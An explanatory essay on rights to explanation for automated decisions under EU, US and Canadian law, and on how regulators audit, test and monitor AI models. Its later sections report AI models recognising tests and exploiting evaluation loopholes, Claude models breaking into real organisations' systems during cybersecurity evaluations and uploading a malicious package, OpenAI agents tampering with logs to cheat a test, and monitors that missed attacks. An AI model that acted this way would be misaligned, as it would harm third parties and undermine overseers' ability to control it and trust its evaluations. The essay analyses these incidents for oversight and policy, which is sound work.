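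Many people may have to wait much longer than December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. Deployers are operators, so on a literal reading this exemption covers Article 86 too. The European Parliament and Council add in a recital that the exemption extends to further copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy an unchanged recruitment tool in 2029 and owe rejected candidates no explanation under Article 86 if the developer had sold the first copy by November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

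Article 86 also applies only "to the extent" that EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere. Górski concludes that it won't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers that. A court might still use Article 86 to fill small gaps, but borrowers are unlikely to gain much.

Job candidates could gain more. If a manager rejects someone after reading a recruitment tool's ranking, the GDPR may not require an explanation of the logic, because a person made the decision. Article 86 would, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the article, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

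Enforcement is uncertain too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries have yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk in May 2026, and has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

### Refusal notices in the United States

A US lender that turns down a loan application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender either to state the specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. The duty applies whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision, so US applicants avoid the European dispute over what counts as an automated decision.

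In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to understand. A later administration can withdraw this guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

The reasons a lender gives can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently.

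Lenders also have some freedom to choose the reasons. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for the length of their credit history and 15 for paying on time. People who only just passed average 20 and 18, while all applicants average 12 and 22. Under the first method, credit history is the bigger problem, with a gap of 10 points against 3. Under the second, it is late payment, with a gap of 7 against 2. When a system uses dozens of factors and a notice lists about four, the choice of method can determine which reasons the applicant sees. Bordt and colleagues found the same problem with the choice of comparison group in SHAP.

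### What financial supervisors accept

Financial supervisors mostly want to know whether a bank understands and controls its own models. Canada's banking supervisor published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, the supervisor expects banks and insurers to keep a list of their models, including AI models, rate each one's risk, and examine the riskier ones more closely. Applicants cannot use the guideline to demand an explanation.

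In a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to let banks use some models that the banks cannot fully explain, in return for better performance, provided that the banks properly assess and manage the risks and have adequate safeguards.

They are more cautious about models that determine a bank's capital, the money it must hold to absorb losses. Supervisors could limit complex models to certain kinds of lending or set an output floor. For example, if the standard method requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 70%, the bank must hold at least €70 million, even if its own model produces a lower figure. This limits the damage if the model contains an error that nobody can find.

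A bank may persuade its supervisor that an opaque model is accurate and well controlled, but under the GDPR it must still give the applicant an explanation. The CJEU did not make an exception for accurate models. If the bank cannot provide an explanation, its only lawful option may be to use a different model for that decision.

### Can companies comply?

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* acknowledges that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. The EU still demands explanations, and much of what the CJEU requires is available for any model, such as which data went in and how changing them would affect the result.

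The harder part is the "principles actually applied". If this means the general criteria and how they affected the result, a bank can describe them for a points table and test some of them for a classifier. If it means the route from input to output, no bank can fully describe it for a large neural network. The CJEU's rejection of step-by-step descriptions suggests the first meaning. But for the mathematical reasons given earlier, a counterfactual may be true only for the exact values it mentions. The court did not say whether such a narrow statement is enough.

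*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks post-hoc explanation methods by how closely their properties match those the AI Act requires, such as whom the explanation is for and whether it concerns an individual output. A bank could use the ranking to narrow its choice. But a method with all the right properties can still give a false explanation of a particular refusal, so the bank would also have to test the method on its own model.

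*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers accompany each explanation with a card that makes its limitations clear. A developer could supply the card under Article 13, and the deployer could use it when writing an explanation under Article 86. The card would be a good place to state facts that make an explanation more informative, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. But a card that only warns of limitations would not improve a poor explanation.

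Górski makes the more basic objection that technical explanations often tell people too little, such as that a black box was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights they can't connect to their own situation. The company then complies on paper while the person gains nothing, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". An applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal still doesn't know whether the lender is legally allowed to count age against them.

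Górski therefore wants the law to require a justification as well as a technical explanation. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science, which separates how someone arrived at an idea from whether good reasons support it. A chemist may think of a theory in a dream, but other chemists will judge it by the evidence. Similarly, a bank would have to show that legal and procedural norms support its refusal, however its model reached that decision.

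To give our applicant such a justification, the bank might state that borrowers with a recent debt collection account default much more often, that the law allows the bank to consider this, and that it has checked the account. The applicant could dispute each point.

A bank could write a respectable justification for a refusal that depended on something else. If the applicant's religion tipped the decision, an accurate paragraph about debt collection would hide this. Górski's proposal partly guards against this by keeping the technical explanation, which fits the CJEU's insistence on what the company "actually applied". A bank could also have staff reverse any refusal they cannot justify independently. The reasons would then affect the decision, but the bank would have to pay people to review every refusal.

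### Evidence that can overturn a decision

An explanation can also be accurate and still not help someone win a complaint. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes between recourse and contestation. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change before trying again, while someone contesting it says that it was wrong and needs evidence of this.

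They compare the decision that a bank should make by its own standards with the one it does make:

should approve if p(x) > τ

does approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x stands for the applicant's true details and x̃ for the details in the bank's records. Among people with such details, the true share who repay is p, and the model's estimate of that share is p̂. The cutoff τ reflects how much risk the bank has chosen to accept.

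People often look for mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.80. Its model gives an applicant who asks for €10,000 a 0.70 chance, and an explanation shows that asking for €11,000 would raise this to 0.72. A larger loan should not make repayment more likely, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. But the true figures could be 0.74 and 0.73, in which case the bank should refuse both loans. The applicant has found a fault in the model but has not shown that the bank was wrong to refuse the loan.

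Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that standard methods, including counterfactuals and anchors, can reveal only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case. They identify three kinds of evidence that do give a bank reason to reverse its decision:

- **Incorrect data.** The bank's records are wrong, and the correct details would have led to approval.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models with equally good support would have approved the applicant.
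- **Overruling evidence.** The bank ignored a fact that would have changed the decision, such as large savings at another bank.

They rate overruling evidence the strongest because it bears on whether this particular person would repay. The other two concern only what the bank should conclude from the details it considers.

Conflicting models are probably the weakest of the three. A bank might have ten equally accurate models that each refuse 20% of applicants, but all ten agree on refusing only 12%. If it reversed every refusal on which the models disagreed, it would in effect lower its standards and lend to more people who default. Applicants also have no practical way to train rival models, so they would depend on the bank to look for disagreements.

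Explanations can help people contest decisions by showing them where to look for errors. An applicant who is told "Without the debt collection account, we would have approved the loan" knows which record to check first, although the explanation does not prove that the refusal was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise notes that errors sometimes originate outside the model's internal logic. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence their paper describes.

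### One refusal under each rule

Suppose our applicant, the high earner with a recent debt collection account, had applied for a €20,000 loan at a bank in Vienna in December 2026.

| Rule | Does it help our applicant now? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, though the right to an explanation requires an automated decision | A copy of their data and an account of how the bank used it |
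| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Yes, if Austria has put it into effect | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No, it starts in December 2027 | Information for the bank, not the applicant |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, and it will probably add little for loans | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | Only if they had applied in the United States | The principal reasons, such as a debt collection account |
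| Canada's Guideline E-23 | No | Closer control of models by Canadian banks and insurers |

If the debt collection account belongs to somebody else with the same name, the applicant's most useful right is the simplest one, the right to a copy of their data. The copy would reveal the mistake, and the applicant could have it corrected without learning anything about the model. A US notice would also point them to the record that contains the mistake.

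If the account is their own, an applicant could learn from a counterfactual explanation whether they would qualify once it is more than two years old. They would also need the bank to confirm that nothing else would then disqualify them and that it does not plan to replace the model before they reapply.

The applicant may instead accept that the record is correct and object that someone who earns €180,000 can easily repay €20,000. In the FCA experiment, the decision tree did not use this applicant's income. An accurate explanation would show that, but the applicant would still need someone at the bank with the authority to consider it. Of the rules in the table, the Consumer Credit Directive provides the clearest route to such a review, although the reviewer can still refuse the loan.

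## What can a regulator learn without an explanation?

A regulator has to judge a model that makes thousands of decisions rather than a single decision, and it can learn a good deal without an explanation by testing the model, counting its decisions, reading the developer's records and investigating failures. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should rely more on validation, or checking that a system's outputs are reliable and consistent. They think validation is more practical than explanation for systems that work well but nobody understands, though they would still require explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

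### What a clean test proves

Suppose a bank tries a language model on 1,000 customer letters, and it never reveals another customer's data. The failure rate could still be above zero, but the bank can put a limit on it. If the model fails on each letter with probability p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the true leak rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n letters would contain no leaks less than 5% of the time. A run of n letters without a leak therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 letters the limit is 0.3%, so a bank that handles 200,000 letters a year could still have up to 600 leaks.

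To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000, the bank needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the bank needs about 474,000 tests in total, with no second failure.

A computer can process 300,000 short letters fairly cheaply, but long tasks cost much more. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic examined in September 2026, each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 300,000 runs would take about 340 years of model time. A developer can do many runs at once but still has to pay for them and check the results.

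### When the test differs from real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. If the bank runs the same 100 letters 3,000 times each, it learns little about how the system handles other letters. If its checkers miss half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

A mismatch between tests and use can do far more damage. Suppose the model never leaks data in its replies to English letters but does so in 10% of its replies to Welsh letters, which make up 1% of the post. If the bank tests only English letters, it can get 300,000 clean results and announce a leak rate below one in 100,000 when the true rate is one in 1,000.

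Models that can recognise a test cause a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 3,000 of the 300,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves in use. The limit is then one in 1,000, but the tester can't calculate this without knowing what share of tests the model recognises.

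Models can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had been asked to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, while writing that its surroundings were simulated.

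Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. The situation was in fact fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for the real world.

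### Counting decisions by group

An auditor can look for discrimination by counting a bank's real decisions or by sending the model pairs of applications that differ in only one detail. Arcuschin and colleagues used pairs that differed only in religion.

Auditing real decisions takes a lot of data. If a bank approves about 60% of applicants, an auditor needs roughly 4,600 people in each of two groups to estimate the gap in approval rates to within two percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many people. A large lender has enough applicants to compare men with women, but perhaps not enough to examine women over 60 from one religious minority. An auditor who compares 100 pairs of groups should expect about five false alarms at the usual 95% standard, even if the bank treats everyone alike.

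A gap between groups in real loan decisions may come from differences in income or debt, so the auditor still has to find out why it exists. Paired applications, which differ only in the trait being tested, mostly rule out those other causes, but they reveal only the differences the auditor thought to test. An auditor who tests only religion and sex will not discover that the model penalises people who write in short sentences. Neither method can show whether a particular applicant should have received the loan.

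### Records of data and design

A developer's records can reveal problems before anyone is harmed. In the pneumonia case, engineers who read a note about how hospitals treated asthmatic patients would have known that these patients' low death rate was misleading. An examiner who only ran the model would have seen low risk scores for asthmatics without knowing why.

Records also document decisions that outsiders could not discover by questioning the model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now calls leaving out the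 tasks a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

A developer's records describe what it did and intended, but the model may have learned something else. A bank can truthfully record that it removed religion from its data even though its classifier infers religion from names and postcodes. An examiner therefore has to compare the records with test results.

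### Logs of decisions and monitoring in use

If the bank logs each decision, including the model version and the data it received, a court can see the facts about our applicant's refusal and an expert can rerun the decision. Without the log, even full access to the bank's current model may be useless, because the bank may have replaced the version it used to refuse the loan.

The bank has to keep the logs long enough and store them where the system cannot change them. The EU's AI Act generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, though lawmakers postponed this duty to December 2027. Six months can be too short. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that had taken place in January, and it would have lost the evidence if it had deleted its transcripts after six months. Secure storage matters because AI agents can interfere with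 their own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they also tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to cheat on a test.

Somebody also has to search the logs. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million. Its software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model reviewed. The larger search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, so without the logs perhaps nobody would have connected the intrusions with Claude.

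Monitoring means checking a system's behaviour while people use it. It covers real cases instead of a tester's guesses about them, and can reveal changes such as a rise in defaults after a recession. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

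A few uneventful weeks are weaker evidence when failures are hard to notice. A bank quickly hears about a chatbot that insults customers, but it may never hear from creditworthy people it refused. A clean record in ordinary use is also weak evidence of how a system will behave in unusual conditions, like those in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

An automated monitor can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested one that reads transcripts afterwards and found that it would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, probably too few to catch the attack. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them. But with another model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. Both findings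 support Davies and Bearman's call for companies to report how their monitors perform with and without the reasoning.

### Reconstructing an attack

An incident report can combine these kinds of evidence. Anthropic had the transcripts, the models and its training records, and it published two accounts of the same attacks about six weeks apart. The accounts differ in important ways.

The transcripts showed the order of events in some detail. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and decided to upload a malicious package between the 60th and 69th. It then spent hundreds of actions trying to open an email account and looking for a phone number and the money to pay for one. It published the package at around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

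Establishing why Claude did this was much harder. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, and the company judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Several experiments changed Mythos 5's view. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the attack to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, but during the attack the model had clearly said so in response to only about 1% of it.

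They also reran the model from the middle of the transcript after editing what it had just seen. At one point, adding signs that the setting was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. So the model does not seem to have kept going because it believed it was in a simulation. When a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its planned route in every rerun, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

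Rerunning the model also made one event look less reassuring. Another of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the single outcome in the log was probably lucky.

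Other questions stayed open. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when asked about its actions. Its answers acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when it was told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. A tool that translates the model's internal state into sentences gave signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated. But the tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The company found no single root cause in the model's training. It also relied heavily on AI models to classify the transcripts and could not check all of their classifications by hand.

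These findings come from a company investigating itself. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of its incidents, initially for eight weeks. Even Anthropic's September account needed corrections within days. For example, it had said the research model broke into several neighbouring systems, when the model had entered only one.

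Reports from several companies can also reveal a shared cause that each company would miss on its own. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner, Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* connects Irregular with breaches at other AI companies and concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations. That is only part of the explanation, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

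### How much access does an examiner need?

Many audits involve little more than sending questions to a model, which anyone with an account can do if the model is public. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more access. An examiner limited to queries has to guess which inputs might cause a failure. An examiner who has the model's parameters, or weights, can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, and can retrain a copy to find out whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. Documentation helps the examiner decide what to look for.

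| Access | What an examiner can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Choose inputs and compare the outputs | Failures nobody thought to try, and abilities the model does not show |
| Weights and activations | Search for failures more efficiently, retrain a copy and study its internal state | How the developer trained the model, and what its own tests found |
| Documents and staff | Check training decisions, earlier tests and past incidents | Anything the developer never measured or recorded |

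Developers worry that wider access will leak valuable or dangerous information. Casper and colleagues reply that examiners can work through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises, so they don't need their own copy of the weights.

The Anthropic investigation supports the case for access to documents and staff more clearly than the case for access to weights. The tools that read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence. Much of the evidence that changed the company's view came from rerunning the model at chosen points in a transcript. An examiner could do that without seeing the weights, but would need the transcripts and the exact version of the model, which ordinary customers do not have.

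Access has grown unevenly since 2024. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

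A regulator can learn something useful by reading a developer's own argument, even without testing the model. After studying Anthropic's February risk report and some private material, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. An outsider who only queried the model could not have judged that argument.

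Long visits do not remove uncertainty either. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated doubling of pace could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

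Developers agreed to all of this voluntarily. A company that dislikes an examiner's questions can shorten or refuse the next visit. The companies that METR examines also supply the model access it uses for its research. A regulator therefore needs its own legal powers to get dependable evidence.

### Who can demand the information?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access through a controlled connection or other technical means, including source code, so it is not limited to querying the model. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

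The Commission's first major use of these powers may concern the 2026 break-ins. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

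Some lawyers argue that these tests fall under the Act's research exemption, which covers research and testing before a model goes on the market but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can say they never meant to test in the real world, while the Commission can answer that their models attacked real organisations. If the companies' reading is right, the Commission would have the least power over tests of unreleased models, which often run without the usual safeguards.

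The Commission also needs people who can use the access. METR helps by giving the AI Office technical assistance, but it has also worked with the companies the office supervises.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The incident reports are confidential, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so the public cannot yet judge how well reporting works.

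SB 53's definitions are narrow. An incident generally counts only if somebody is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's break-ins probably would not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents come closer to qualifying, since they tried to tamper with logs. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a developer that reaches the same abilities with less computing power can fall outside it.

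New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Unlike the EU's law, neither state law gives officials a right to test a model themselves. None of these duties for frontier developers requires our applicant's bank to count or log its refusals. For those records, an examiner has to rely on banking and discrimination law and, from December 2027, on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

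## How should policymakers decide when gaps remain?

Even an examiner with full access to a model and its records will leave some questions open, so officials still face the evidence dilemma of whether to act early or wait. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems improve from month to month while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, yet a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work.

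A regulator can err by restricting a sound system or by permitting a harmful one. Harm from a permitted system is easier to notice, because a family whose relative dies waiting for hospital care will rarely connect the death with a ban on software that would have shortened the wait.

### A triage tool that may be flawed

Imagine a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Its regulator believes there is an 80% chance that the tool is sound, in which case using it would bring a gain of 100, measured in something like years of healthy life. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case using it would bring a loss of 600. The expected value of approving it is

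0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40

The regulator should refuse the tool, even though it is probably sound, because approving it has a negative expected value and refusing it has a value of 0. Approval would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were below one in seven.

Now suppose the regulator can test the tool first. The test catches three flaws in four and never fails a sound tool, so the chance that a flawed tool gets through is 5% instead of 20%. Approving the tool if it passes is worth

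0.8 × 100 − 0.05 × 600 = 50

If the test also failed one sound tool in ten, the value would drop to 42.

The regulator could instead order a pilot at a tenth of full scale that always reveals which kind of tool it is. The pilot itself is worth a tenth of −40, or −4, because a flawed tool would harm some patients while the pilot lasted. But afterwards the regulator approves the tool only if it is sound, so the total is

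−4 + 0.8 × 100 = 76

This does not count the benefit lost to delay, but the pilot is still better than the test unless the delay removes about a third of the benefit of full release. Running the test first and then the pilot is better still, at 85, because the test keeps most flawed tools out of the pilot.

None of this requires anyone to explain how the tool works. The test and the pilot are valuable because they can change the regulator's decision, and an explanation would be valuable only if it could change the decision too.

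Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use an economic model to show that the best policy has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow release at once or require a trial on a limited number of users. If there is a trial, the regulator then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. Developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model. But developers do not bear all the harm their systems cause, so their choices about testing and release are not the best for society.

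Economists often suggest taxing harm in such cases to give developers a reason to be careful, but a tax can fail if the developer is too optimistic. If the triage tool's developer had to pay 600 for a flawed tool but believed the chance of a flaw was only 2%, it would expect to pay 12 and gain 98, so it would release the tool without a pilot. To offset this optimism with a higher tax, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer was. It usually does not know this, but it can order a pilot anyway.

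### When the sum breaks down

A real regulator seldom knows that the chance of a flaw is 20%. Experts might put it anywhere between 5% and 40%.

| Choice | Value if the chance of a flaw is 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve at once | 65 | −40 | −180 |
| Test first | 87.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Pilot first | 101.5 | 76 | 42 |

Across the range of expert views, approval goes from clearly good to disastrous, but the pilot is worth running in every case. It would stay worthwhile until the chance of a flaw reached about 65%. The regulator can therefore order the pilot without settling the experts' disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives similar advice about AI's future in general. It recommends investments that are useful in many scenarios over waiting for consensus, because experts may keep disagreeing until events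 show who was right.

Irreversible harm is a harder problem because it removes the advantage of starting small. The pilot limits the loss to 60 only if hospitals can switch the tool off and the damage then stops. Suppose instead that the developer publishes the model's parameters at the start of the pilot, and hospitals everywhere copy it. If the tool is flawed, the full loss of 600 follows whatever the regulator does next. The pilot is then worth

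0.8 × 110 − 0.2 × 600 = −32

where the 110 is the gain from the pilot plus the gain from full release. The regulator should refuse. Guerreiro and colleagues also find trials valuable when a developer can reverse the release. They contrast two earlier economic models. In one, society learns about a possible disaster as time passes, which gives it a reason to delay adoption. In the other, people learn about the risk by using the technology, which can justify adopting it faster if they can stop.

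A pilot may also reveal nothing. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the chance of learning something from a trial with m users is

(m/κ)^α

as long as m is below κ, the number of users that guarantees an answer. The exponent α, which is less than 1, reflects how much a small trial can reveal. If κ is 10,000 patients and α is 0.5, a pilot with 2,500 patients has a 50% chance of giving an answer, and one with 100 patients has a 10% chance.

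If our pilot has a 50% chance of giving an answer, its value drops from 76 to 36, assuming the regulator refuses the tool when no answer comes. If the pilot could never have given an answer and the regulator approves the tool anyway, the value is −44, which is worse than approving it immediately. This mistake is easy to make when a flaw is rare. A flaw that harms one patient in 10,000 has an 82% chance of harming nobody in a pilot with 2,000 patients.

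Tests can mislead regulators in the same way. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) contrasts AI tests with car crash tests. Engineers understand why a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand a slower one, but no comparable theory links a model's test scores to its behaviour in daily use. A large random sample of real cases can make up for the missing theory, but most standard AI tests don't use one. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

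### Precaution

The precautionary principle is that governments should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved it will occur. The best argument for it is that a society can usually recover from going without a useful tool for a few years, but may not recover from a catastrophe.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines the principle in the debate over whether AI systems might suffer. There, the principle calls for measures to minimise suffering in any AI with a significant probability of sentience, the capacity to feel, as long as the measures are fairly cheap. The objection is that officials cannot confidently apply the principle unless they can confidently judge whether an AI meets that threshold. Researchers do not agree on what counts as a sign of consciousness, how to weigh the signs or whether they apply to AI at all.

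The triage regulator has a similar problem. Its threshold for approval is about 14%, and the experts' estimates fall on both sides. Defenders of precaution can argue that a measure that does little harm doesn't need a precise threshold, since the pilot makes sense at any chance of a flaw up to about 65%. This argument doesn't justify an outright ban, which would do more harm if the tool is sound.

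### Evidence before commitment

Other researchers worry more about governments adopting rules too soon. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They feared that major legislation could do more harm than good if its drafters did not clearly understand the risks. They wrote during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed the same month.

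They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to that of existing technology. The same idea applies to triage. If the tool overlooks 30 urgent cases in 10,000 and nurses working without it overlook 25, the tool's marginal harm is five more missed cases per 10,000.

While gaps remain, Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a model with a particular dangerous ability, to candidate responses. People who disagree about whether something will happen may still agree on what to do if it does.

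Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers also tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure, and a disaster without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, but nine successes establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 28%.

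Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 writers had undisclosed ties to companies. The article was later updated with a note that some of its writers had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not prove the argument wrong.

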